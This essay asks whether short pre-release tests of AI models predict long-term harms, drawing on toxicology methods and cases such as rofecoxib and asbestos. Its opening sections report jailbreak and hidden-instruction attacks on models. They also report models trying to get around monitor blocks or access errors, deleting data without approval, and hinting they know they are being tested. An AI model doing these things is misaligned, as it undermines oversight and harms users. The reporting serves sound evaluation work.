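# Whether short tests before release predict the long-term harms of AI models

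## Short tests, long-term harms and the inference between them

Before a company releases a new AI model, its own staff and some outside groups test it. They measure its skills, attack its safeguards and watch how it behaves in staged situations. Most of these tests take between a few minutes and a few weeks. After the release, very many people may use the same model at once, some of them daily for months or years. Companies and governments still have to judge the long-term harms of that use largely from the tests done before release.

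A *short stress test* is an intensive test, lasting minutes to weeks, that evaluators run on a model before release to bring out its strongest capabilities or worst behaviour. A *long-term harm* is one that appears late, builds up through repeated use, or becomes likely only over very many uses. Toxicologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. They often judge the effects of years of contact with a chemical from studies that last days or months.

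### What evaluators test, and for how long

Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. One long example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the most capable model the company had widely released by September 2026.

A capability test measures the best that a model can do. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, and it got 56% right, compared with an average of 22% for 36 virologists. In a hacking test with 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, Astra got full marks, though OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the published flaws. OpenAI treats such scores as a lower bound, since better prompts or longer runs might raise them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed in November, kept the same three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity,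 and AI self-improvement).

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model misbehave. A common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. OpenAI lets an automated attacker try repeatedly, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. Gray Swan, a firm that builds attack tools, hid harmful instructions in outside material that the model reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

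Behaviour tests give the model a choice and record what it does. In one test, a second model blocks an action as unsafe, and evaluators check whether the tested model tries to take the action anyway. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. When the barrier was an access error or a policy notice, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. OpenAI also used a program to simulate users in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and measured the share of the model's replies that followed company policy.

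Trials with people are slower and more expensive than computer tests. In an uplift study, researchers give only one of two groups access to a model, then compare how well the groups do a task such as laboratory work. For Astra's biology assessment, OpenAI drew on earlier uplift studies, added question sets, and wrote that further uplift studies might change its conclusion. The newsletter issue *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) argues for computer tests whose scores track the results of uplift studies, because they cost roughly a tenth as much and evaluators can repeat them for every new model. Most academic trials are also small. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on 39 systems built on language models and found only five with more than 30 participants. Two papers followed people in ordinary use, one for three days and the other for over six months.

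A set of questions can run in seconds, and a laboratory session with users takes minutes or hours. Outside testers are limited more by how long the developer gives them access to the model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published access times; an AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, gave the dates of its access to GPT-5.5. It had agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to Astra and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The other testers in the table are METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do on their own, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

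| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about one week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | three working days | miclchen |
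| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | eight days | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | four business days | NPR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | three days | OpenAI |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives as an appropriate minimum for most systemic risks. Many developers don't disclose their periods, so those in the table may not be typical.

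It is hard to establish whether testing has become much shorter. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeated the comparison. But METR had three weeks with o3. For GPT-4, the public record shows that OpenAI began recruiting testers about seven months before launch, but not how long each tester had the model. OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report by saying that automation had made its testing more efficient.

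Short access limits what testers will conclude. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. After three days of access to Astra, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test.

Some testing is now moving earlier. OpenAI plans to let outside groups assess models during training, though it has named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The company also requires a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026)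 goes further, proposing a legal minimum of 10 days of testing before a developer may use a new model internally. The minimum could later rise to 90 days, because problems with memory, long tasks and large groups of AI agents are hard to bring out quickly. Even 90 days, which is long by present standards, would cover only a fraction of the time over which a harm that takes years develops.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what follows for people

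*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's capability for harm from its propensity to use that capability harmfully. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent letter but refuse nearly everyone who asks for one. The paper excludes structural risks, which depend especially on how a model interacts with social, political and economic forces. Tests of the model reveal less about these risks.

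A model's effect on people is a separate question from its capabilities and behaviour, and it matters most for long-term harm. For emotional reliance, a capability test could establish that a model can keep up a warm, attentive conversation for hours. A behaviour test could establish whether it encourages a lonely user to stay or suggests that he ring a friend. Whether he sees his friends less after six months depends on the model's replies, but also on how often he talks to it and what else he has in his life. OpenAI's simulated conversations measure how the model tends to reply. Because a program plays the user, they can't measure effects on a person's friendships.

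### Delayed, cumulative and rare harms

A delayed harm appears some time after its cause. For example, a trainee bookkeeper lets a model reconcile the accounts for a year. Her work looks fine until the service goes down and she finds she never learned to do it herself. Toxicologists call the time between an exposure and its effect the *latency*. A study that ends before the latency has passed will miss the effect, however carefully the researchers run it.

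A cumulative harm grows with repetition. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about one difficult email, later about most of his emails, and then about what to say to his sister. Eight months later, he is uneasy about deciding anything alone. An evaluator who read any single conversation would find nothing wrong with it. Ten thousand such conversations, each with a different person, would not reveal the problem either, because none of those people would have come back often enough.

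Other harms are rare in each use and become likely only over many uses. An office assistant might handle files correctly for months and then delete a shared folder without asking. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, and an automated monitor flagged 34 cases, or about one task in 1,600, of behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval. At that rate, a person who gives the model one such task a day would wait more than four years, on average, for the first case, while a company that runs 10,000 a day would see about six daily. OpenAI cautions against applying the rate to use outside the company. A test of 300 tasks would most likely have found no cases.

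### The vocabulary of toxicology

A *hazard* is something's capacity to cause harm. *Risk* is the probability that the harm occurs under given conditions, usually combined with its severity. Drain cleaner is a serious hazard, but a bottle of it in a locked cupboard poses little risk because there is little *exposure*, which for a chemical means contact with it. For an AI model, exposure means who uses it, how often, for how long and for what.

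*Dose* is how much of the suspected cause a person receives. Toxicologists commonly measure it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. There is no agreed unit for AI models, where dose may mean the amount of use or the intensity of some behaviour, such as how strongly a model flatters.

An *acute* effect follows a single or very brief exposure, a *subchronic* effect follows exposure over weeks to months, and a *chronic* effect follows exposure over a large part of a life. Toxicologists run studies of all these lengths, roughly in that order, because short studies can miss long-term harms. For example, how well someone copes with one evening of drinking is weak evidence of how twenty years of drinking would affect their liver. On this scale, most of the tests in the table above are closest to acute studies, but most of them lack even a brief exposure because no person uses the model in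 the ordinary way.

### From a test result to an effect on people

Anyone who uses a short stress test to forecast a long-term harm relies on a chain:

test result → behaviour in use → exposure → effect on people

Every arrow is an *extrapolation*, an inference from tested conditions to untested ones.

Test results are already an uncertain guide to how a model will behave in use. OpenAI built many of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can rank two models without giving a usable estimate of how often either will fail a customer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. He still sees some value in them, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that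 current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of goals beyond the task.

After release, users find applications and prompts that nobody had tried, and the developer may update the model, so that the version in use is no longer exactly the one tested. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend a gradual release, with monitoring and new tests as evidence comes in.

The last step in the inference, to the effect on people, needs evidence about people over time. Studies that last minutes or hours can mislead because a new tool is exciting at first, as Ma and colleagues point out, and users' trust in a system changes as they keep using it. A one-hour laboratory study could therefore make a product look better or worse than a year of use would.

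Some evaluators say how far ahead their forecasts reach. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months. Such a forecast can be checked once the six months have passed, but it covers only what models will be able to do. Predicting long-term harms would still require inferring them from those capabilities.

### How often a flag or a pass is right

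*Predictive validity* is how well a test result forecasts the later outcome people use it to judge. It differs from reliability, since a test can produce the same result every time and still measure something irrelevant.

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. Suppose evaluators list 1,000 suspected problems with AI models, 20 of which will cause long-term harm. A short test flags 14 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980, which will turn out harmless.

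| | Causes long-term harm | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags it | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| Test passes it | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of the harmful problems that the test flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are right, here 14 of 112, or 12.5%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of passes that are right, here 882 of 888, or 99.3%.

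An evaluator who ran no test and called every model safe would already be right 98% of the time. A pass lowers the estimated chance of harm from 2% to about 0.7%, which is a real gain but a much smaller one than "99.3% right" suggests. A flag raises the estimate from 2% to 12.5%, which is enough to justify investigating the model but not to be sure it will cause harm.

Overall accuracy is no better guide. The test is right in 896 of the 1,000 cases, while the evaluator who calls everything safe is right in 980 but misses all 20 harmful problems. Which of the two does better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For biological risks, *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* treats a missed danger as far worse than a false alarm, and on that view seven false alarms for every true catch may be acceptable.

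The predictive values also depend on how common harm is. If 200 of the 1,000 problems were harmful and the test had the same sensitivity and specificity as before, 64% of its flags would be right, and only 92% of its passes. An evaluator who doesn't know how common a long-term harm is therefore can't say how likely a pass is to be right, even if they know the test's sensitivity. To find out, someone would have to follow up the problems that passed as well as those the test flagged, for as long as the harm takes to appear.

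## How toxicology predicts long-term effects from short studies

For hundreds of chemicals, toxicologists have run both a short study and a long one, so they can check how well the short study predicted the long one's results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory animals. It shows how well a short study in rats predicts a long study in rats, and applying it to people requires a further assumption. According to the National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), regulators treat harm in mammals as an adequate guide to harm in people unless there is evidence to the contrary.

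### From a single dose to two years

The shortest standard test, which dates from the 1920s, estimates the *LD50*, or median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of a group of animals. Zwickl, Graham and colleagues describe the basic design in *Principles and Procedures for Assessment of Acute Toxicity Incorporating In Silico Methods*. Experimenters give rodents one dose, or several within 24 hours, and observe them for two weeks. Toxicologists use the result to classify chemicals by hazard, compare them, and choose starting doses for longer studies, but it is a poor guide to the effect of small daily doses.

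In the longer studies, researchers give several groups of animals the chemical every day, each group at a different dose, and leave one group untreated for comparison. They record the animals' weight and behaviour, test their blood, and examine their organs under a microscope at the end.

| Study | Typical length | What it measures | What it is not meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD50 (acute) | up to one day of dosing, two weeks of observation | the dose that kills half the animals | effects of small, repeated doses |
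| 28-day (subacute) | 4 weeks | early damage to organs | effects that take months to develop |
| 90-day (subchronic) | 13 weeks | damage from repeated doses, and a dose without visible harm | cancer and diseases of old age |
| Two-year (chronic) | 104 weeks | cancer and other slow diseases | very rare effects, or harm before birth |

A 90-day rat study usually has about 10 animals of each sex at each dose, while a two-year cancer study has about 50. Even with groups of 50, a study will probably miss a cancer that occurs in one animal in a thousand, which is partly why researchers use doses far above those people encounter.

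The main result of a repeated-dose study is the *no-observed-adverse-effect level*, or NOAEL, the highest tested dose at which researchers find no harmful difference from the untreated animals. The NOAEL depends partly on which doses they test. If they test 5, 50 and 500 milligrams and see damage only at 500, the NOAEL is 50, although damage might begin at 60 or at 400. It also depends on the number of animals, since no cases among 10 rats is weaker evidence than no cases among 100. Many toxicologists now prefer the *benchmark dose*, which they estimate by fitting a curve to the results from all the groups and finding the dose that produces a small, fixed amount of harm.

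### Dividing by a thousand

Suppose that a 90-day rat study finds no adverse effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. A regulator wants a daily limit for people who will be exposed for life, and no longer study exists. The usual method is to divide by a series of *uncertainty factors*, one for each gap in the evidence:

- 10 for the step from animals to people
- 10 for differences between people
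- 10 for the step from subchronic to chronic exposure

The limit is 50 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg/day, or 3.5 mg a day for a 70 kg person.

Regulators expect nearly everyone to be safe at this dose, but they do not expect people to fall ill at 0.06. The calculation sets a cautious limit and does not predict the dose at which harm begins. The method also assumes that the chemical does no harm below some dose. *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983) excludes substances that cause cancer because toxicologists have not generally accepted such a threshold for them.

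The first two tens came from a single factor of 100, which Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 1954 for food additives. It allowed for differences between species, for sick or sensitive people, and for possible interactions between chemicals in the diet. Later toxicologists split it into two tens, then split each ten into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how strongly the organs react to it. For the step from animals to people, the parts are 4 and 2.5. If measurements show that people and rats absorb and remove a chemical in the same way, the regulator can replace the 4 with 1, which in the example would raise the limit from 0.05 to 0.2 mg/kg/day.

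The third factor of ten was added later. By 1976, the FDA was dividing by 1,000 when its only studies were subchronic ones in two species, and it later divided by 2,000 when they covered only one species. Dourson and Stara, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, then looked for data to support the practice. They took 52 comparisons from a 1963 collection of studies in rats and dogs. Each compared a study lasting 30 to 210 days with a two-year study of the same chemical. They divided the short study's effect level by the long study's, so a ratio of 5 means the effect level in the long study was a fifth of that in the short one.

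More than half of the ratios were 2 or less, and about 96% were below 10. Dourson and Stara concluded that a factor of 10 was reasonable and usually included a margin of safety. In a second collection, 34 of 41 ratios were 1 or less, and the rest were below 3. Dourson and Stara also suggested that regulators could publish a range instead of a single limit, which would show how much of the limit comes from caution. For a 90-day mouse study with a NOAEL of 100 mg/kg/day, dividing by three factors of 10 gives a limit of 0.1 mg/kg/day, while using average values for the three steps gives about 1.6.

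### What later comparisons found

Zarn and O’Brien (2017), in *Current pesticide dietary risk assessment in light of comparable animal study NOAELs*, repeated the comparison with many more chemicals, using a database of rat studies on 436 pesticides. The table gives their results for studies in which each dose was at most eight times the one below it. The average is a geometric mean, which suits ratios because a few very large values distort it less than they would an arithmetic mean.

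| Shorter study, compared with the two-year study | Pesticides | Average ratio of NOAELs | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-day | 82 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 90-day | 150 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| Reproduction study, about 18 weeks | 166 | 1.0 | 6.4 |

The ratio of the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) in a 90-day study to the NOAEL in a two-year study is close to 1 on average, but it varies widely among pesticides. For about one pesticide in 20, the ratio is 10 or more.

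Part of that spread comes from the design of the studies. If the doses tested are eight times apart, a slight difference between two groups of rats can change the NOAEL by a factor of eight. Rats also eat less for their weight as they grow, so a constant concentration of pesticide in the feed gives an old rat a smaller dose than a young one. Reporting the average dose over a two-year study will therefore make the pesticide seem harmful at a lower dose than it really is. Zarn and O'Brien corrected for this by comparing concentrations in feed where they could, and concluded that the pesticides were about equally toxic in short and long studies.

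Regulators often set no single-day limit for pesticides with no clear acute effect, because they assume the lifetime limit also covers occasional high doses. But if some of these pesticides are about as toxic over weeks as over years, a person who eats a lot of peaches in the summer may be less protected than regulators assume.

Based on such comparisons, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) now recommends a factor of 2 for the step from subchronic to chronic, in place of the older 10 (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*). In the worked example, this would raise the limit fivefold, to 50 ÷ (10 × 10 × 2) = 0.25 mg/kg/day.

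A factor of 2 is close to the average ratio, so many chemicals will exceed it. If the ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an average of 1.4 and a 95th percentile of 10, nearly four in ten are above 2. Bennekou and colleagues reply that poor study design causes most of the excess, because the ratios move towards 1 as studies come closer to the official guidelines on doses and numbers of animals. Their argument is plausible for the average chemical but weaker for the few with large ratios, because comparing two NOAELs can't show whether a study was badly designed or the chemical really does more harm over time.

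The choice of doses can also distort the ratio. In one reviewed set of paired studies, the average ratio was 1.6 when the two studies had overlapping doses and 11.6 when they did not. If the long-term study uses only much lower doses, its NOAEL will be much lower regardless of the chemical's effects.

The lower factor also applies only if the 90-day study is reliable and measures things that matter in long-term exposure. Under the guidance, regulators should judge 28-day studies case by case, because these studies often leave out measurements and are not expected to detect chronic effects. If a 28-day study is good enough, regulators can consider a factor of 6.

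No such factor is suitable for a chemical that accumulates in the body, because the same daily dose leads to a much larger amount in the body in a long study than in a short one. Suppose a chemical has a half-life of one year, meaning the body takes a year to remove half of it. After 90 days of equal daily doses, an animal would carry about 16% of the amount at which intake and removal balance. After two years, it would carry 75%.

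A short study and a long study can have similar NOAELs but find different harms. A 90-day study might find enlarged livers above 50 mg/kg/day, and a two-year study might find liver cancer above the same dose. The ratio of the two NOAELs would be 1, and a limit based on the short study might well protect people from both harms, but nobody could tell from the ratio that the chemical causes cancer.

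The default factor of 100, which allows for differences between animals and people and among people, is not always as cautious as it looks. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) disputes the common belief that it covers the worst case. The European Food Safety Authority has kept the factor for now but wants an international group to review it.

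### Acute-to-chronic ratios in fish and water fleas

Ecotoxicologists, who study chemicals in the environment, often make a bolder inference. They estimate the concentration of a chemical that is safe for months or years using only a test of how much kills fish in 96 hours or immobilises water fleas in 48.

The *acute-to-chronic ratio* is the concentration that harms half the animals in the short test, divided by the highest concentration that causes no harm in the long one. If half the fish die at 10 milligrams per litre in four days, and the long study finds no harm up to 1 milligram per litre, the ratio is 10. *Acute to chronic ratios in aquatic toxicity* (Ahlers, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2006) reports a median ratio of about 10 for fish and 7 for water fleas, but some chemicals had ratios in the thousands.

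These ratios are larger than those from paired rat studies because the gap in time is larger and the two tests measure different things. The short test counts deaths, while the long one may also record growth and the number of offspring. European regulators allow for this by dividing the lowest acute result by 1,000 when they have only short tests on fish, water fleas and algae. If they have good long-term studies on all three, they divide the lowest long-term result by 10.

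Even a ratio of 1,000 can be far too small. Ethinylestradiol, the synthetic oestrogen in contraceptive pills, kills fish in short tests only at around a milligram per litre. *Collapse of a fish population after exposure to a synthetic estrogen* (Kidd et al., 2007) reports a Canadian experiment in which researchers added it to a whole lake over three summers at about five nanograms per litre, roughly 200,000 times less. Male minnows began to make egg proteins, the fish largely failed to reproduce, and the population almost disappeared. A four-day survival test could not have detected this, because the harm came through reproduction. Knowing what the hormone does in the body would have given better warning than any standard ratio.

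### Haber's rule and the effect of time

The factors and ratios above say little about why a longer exposure should need a lower dose. Fritz Haber, a German chemist who worked on poison gas in the First World War, proposed a simple relation for lethal gases:

C × t = constant

Here C is the concentration and t is the length of exposure. If 100 parts per million (ppm) for one hour does a certain amount of harm, 10 ppm does the same harm in 10 hours.

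Ten Berge, Zwart and Appelman (1986) tested this on animal deaths from about 20 gases and vapours. For many of them, concentration mattered more than time, so they used a more flexible formula:

Cⁿ × t = constant

With n = 1, the formula is Haber's rule. With n = 2, the example of 100 ppm for 1 hour gives 100² × 1 = 10,000. At 10 ppm, 10² × t must also equal 10,000, so the same harm takes 100 hours. With n = 3, it takes 1,000 hours. The reported values of n ranged from about 0.8 to 3.5.

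Because n has such a large effect, American experts who set emergency limits for toxic gases default to the value that gives the lower limit when they don't know n. They use n = 1 to go from a short exposure to a longer one, and n = 3 to go to a shorter one. If the one-hour limit is 100 ppm, n = 1 gives an eight-hour limit of 12.5 ppm, whereas n = 3 would allow 50 ppm. For ten minutes, n = 3 gives a limit of about 180 ppm, whereas n = 1 would allow 600 ppm.

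Haber's rule can also be used to check the uncertainty factors. Two years is about eight times as long as 90 days, so the rule would lower the safe dose by a factor of 8. Macko, Palosaari and Whelan (2021), in *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro*, note that this is close to the traditional 10. However, the average ratio in the paired studies is below 2, so on average longer exposure lowers the safe dose much less than Haber's rule predicts. A ratio that low would correspond to an n of 3 or more.

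The rule works best when damage adds up and the body repairs little of it. It fails when the body clears the substance or recovers between doses. For example, taking 20 paracetamol tablets at once can destroy the liver, but taking two a day for ten days is ordinary use. The rule also fails for some irritants, where the concentration at each moment matters most. *Sensory irritation as a basis for setting occupational exposure limits* gives the example of formaldehyde, where exposing animals for longer did not lower the concentration at which harm began.

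Ten Berge's formula fits more substances, but its values of n come from deaths after exposures of minutes to hours, so they may not hold for milder effects or for months of exposure. The value of n may also change during exposure. Macko and colleagues cite bees that became more sensitive to fungicides as exposure went on. The formula can also fail for very short exposures, because a poison needs time to reach its target and the damage takes time to appear.

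Their own experiment shows how much can depend on this number. They exposed human liver cells to five chemicals and photographed them for 86 hours to see when the cells died. For the drug tamoxifen, the lethal concentration hardly changed after the first 30 hours. For rotenone, a pesticide, it fell steadily. They then extrapolated these trends to 300 days, about the lifetime of a liver cell, and the estimates for the two chemicals differed by a factor of about ten million. But the 86 hours of observation cover little more than 1% of that time, so a small error in the slope, or a repair process that begins in the second week, would change the result enormously.

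Both formulas assume that the same exposure does the same harm at any time of life. Officials in Minnesota had to drop that assumption when they set limits for drinking water. *Focus on Chronic Exposure for Deriving Drinking Water Guidance Underestimates Potential Risk* compares their limits for 63 chemicals. In 45 cases, the lifetime limit was as low as the short-term limit or lower, as one would expect. But in 10 cases the short-term limit was the lowest, and six of those were based on harm to development. The long studies had not covered the most sensitive stages of life. A study that starts with young adult rats can run for two years and still miss damage caused by a few days of exposure before birth.

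### Early signs of cancer in six-month rat studies

Drug companies have a strong reason to predict cancer from shorter studies, since rat cancer studies take two years and use hundreds of animals. Tumours often develop from earlier changes that a pathologist can see under a microscope, such as cells that grow larger, multiply too much, or form patches that look unlike the surrounding tissue. If these changes reliably came before tumours, a six-month study could replace the two-year one.

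Sistare and colleagues (2011), in *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Experience with Decades of Rat Carcinogenicity Testing*, tested the idea on 182 drugs that had already been through two-year studies. They flagged a drug if it showed any one of three warning signs: early tissue changes in the chronic toxicity studies, evidence of disturbed hormones, or damage to genes in laboratory tests.

| | Tumours in two-year study | No tumours | Total |
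|---|---|---|---|
| At least one warning sign | 52 | 54 | 106 |
| No warning sign | 14 | 62 | 76 |
| Total | 66 | 116 | 182 |

The test flagged 52 of the 66 drugs that caused tumours in rats, a sensitivity of 79%. Of the 76 drugs that passed, 62 (82%) caused no tumours. A company that simply assumed its drug would cause none would have been right 64% of the time. Only about half of the flagged drugs caused tumours, so a flag was mainly a reason to run the long study.

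The importance of the 14 missed drugs is debatable. Later reviewers doubted that the tumours were relevant to people, because rats can develop cancers through processes that people lack. The reviewers may be right, but they made that judgement after seeing the tumours. Their doubts also point to a weakness in the comparison, which checks the short study against results in rats although the real concern is cancer in patients.

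Tissue changes alone are much less useful. In *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals*, van der Laan, Buitenhuis and colleagues (2016) examined 289 drugs that do not damage genes. For 239 of them, the subchronic rat studies had found no early changes of the kind that can lead to tumours. Only 143 of those 239 (60%) turned out to cause no tumours in the later cancer studies, while the other 96 caused them. When the researchers also considered how each of the 289 drugs works in the body, they correctly classified 92% of those that caused no tumours in rats. Knowing that a drug acts like oestrogen, for instance, can give researchers reason to suspect it before any tissue looks abnormal.

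Both analyses used drugs whose results already existed, which makes prediction easier. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, therefore organised a test in which predictions were made before the results were known. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Companies predicted the outcome of a two-year rat study before it began, or within its first 14 to 18 months without seeing interim results. Regulators then made their own assessments without knowing the drug or the company.

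The final set had 45 drugs. Regulators judged 12 of them highly unlikely to cause tumours in either rats or people. Nine of the 12 caused no tumours in the rats, two had unclear results, and one caused cancer. Among all 45 drugs, 24 had clearly negative results, so the prediction was informative but far from certain. Regulators expected another 12 drugs to cause tumours in rats but not in people. Only four clearly caused tumours in rats, and the study could not check the prediction about people.

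In 12 of the 45 cases, the company and all the participating regulators had agreed beforehand that the long study would add nothing useful. ICH used these results to revise its S1B guideline in 2022. A company may now argue that it doesn't need a two-year rat study, based on six kinds of evidence: the biology of the drug's target, its effects on other targets, tissue changes in repeated-dose studies, hormonal effects, damage to genes, and effects on the immune system. The argument is easier to make for a well-understood class of drug than for a drug that acts in a new way.

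The drug that caused cancer after a favourable prediction was a treatment for heart disease. In the six-month study, the rats' wombs became heavier and some were abnormally dilated. Neither the company nor the regulators treated this as a sign of cancer risk. In the two-year study, rats on the same doses developed womb cancer, at exposures about twice those expected in patients. Bourcier and colleagues now regard such an increase in weight as possible evidence of a hormonal disturbance that could point to cancer, so the experts had misread a warning in the short study.

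### Rofecoxib and the trials that were too small

Trials in people don't require extrapolating from rats, but they can still be too short or too small to reveal a drug's harms. In 1999, Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials before approval, most for weeks or months, and the FDA saw no clear increase in heart attacks.

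The first strong warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial in which about 8,000 arthritis patients took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. In the full count, 20 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

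A longer trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks, strokes and similar events in people taking rofecoxib than in people taking a placebo. The trial tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, and it included about 2,600 people over three years. There were 1.50 of these events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

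People still disagree about when the risk began. The first report of APPROVe, in 2005, stated that the risk rose only after 18 months of treatment. If so, no trial of a few months could have found it. But the analysts had not used the statistical test they described. With the correct test, the change in risk over time was not statistically significant, and in 2006 the journal published a correction and removed the claim about 18 months.

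Other evidence suggests that the risk began earlier. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) pooled 18 trials and found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack, and that the increase did not clearly depend on the length of the trial. It also indicated that the combined data were enough to show the danger by the end of 2000. The corrected APPROVe data do not establish a delay, but they cannot rule one out because there were few events in the first months.

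A small trial could easily have missed an immediate doubling of the risk. At the rates in APPROVe, a 12-week trial with 500 people in each group would average about 0.9 events on placebo and 1.7 on rofecoxib. Chance alone often produces a larger difference. APPROVe's three years helped because more events could occur, whether or not the danger took time to develop. More patients, or an earlier combined analysis of the existing trials, might have exposed the risk sooner.

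### Asbestos and the decades before disease

Adding more people to a short trial would not have revealed the cancer risk of asbestos. Asbestos fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears 30 to 40 years after the first exposure and rarely within 15. A trial could have followed a million new asbestos workers for five years and found almost no cases.

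The risk of mesothelioma keeps growing for decades, even after exposure to asbestos has stopped. In groups of asbestos workers, the rate rises roughly with the cube of the time since first exposure, so the rate after 40 years is about 500 times the rate after five. Haber's rule can't capture this increase, because its t is the length of the exposure. A man who worked with asbestos for one year at age 20 still has only one year of exposure at 60, but his risk is far higher than it was at 25.

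Rats live only two or three years, and their cancers develop faster than human cancers. In *The effects of the inhalation of asbestos in rats*, Wagner and colleagues (1974) exposed rats to asbestos dust for between one day and two years, then followed them for the rest of their lives. Some of the rats exposed for only one day later developed mesothelioma.

In people, the link became clear when doctors asked patients about their past. In 1960, Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand described 33 people with mesothelioma, nearly all of whom had probably been exposed to asbestos in or near the mines of South Africa's Cape Province. Some had only lived near the mines as children. By then, industry had used asbestos on a large scale for decades, and its use kept growing. Britain recorded 153 deaths from mesothelioma in 1968 and banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. In the early 2020s, the disease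 was still killing more than 2,000 people a year there.

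## From what a model can do to what people do with it

Evaluators test what an AI model can do by giving it a task and scoring its answer, but the model's effect in the world also depends on what people ask, which answers they believe and what they do next. A model with a high score may therefore have much less effect than one with a low score. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they test a chemical on cells in a dish. The test is quicker and cheaper than a study in rats, but they then have to work out what the result means for a whole body.

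### From cells to bodies

The toxicologist decides how much of the chemical reaches cells in a dish, but in a body the gut may absorb only part of it, the liver may change it, and the kidneys may remove it.

The hay fever drug terfenadine disturbs the electrical activity of heart cells at low concentrations. Most patients were not harmed, because the liver converted nearly all of the drug into a safer substance before it reached the heart. But by the early 1990s, doctors had found dangerous heart rhythms in patients who were also taking drugs, such as the antifungal ketoconazole, that block the liver enzyme responsible for this conversion. Some of these patients died. A test on heart cells alone would have overstated the danger for all but a few users.

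Cell tests can also understate a drug's effects. The cancer drug cyclophosphamide does little to cells in a dish because it becomes active only after the liver has changed it. Toxicologists add liver enzymes to some cell tests to catch such cases.

They can also estimate which daily dose would produce a harmful concentration in the blood:

steady concentration = amount entering the blood per day ÷ volume of blood cleared per day

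Suppose a chemical harms cells at 2 milligrams per litre, and the body clears it from 50 litres of blood a day (the same few litres pass through the liver many times). If 100 milligrams enter the blood each day, the concentration will settle at the harmful level.

Nobody has such a formula for AI models. The closest substitute is a trial that measures how much of a model's capability carries over into what its users achieve.

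### Medical advice for the public

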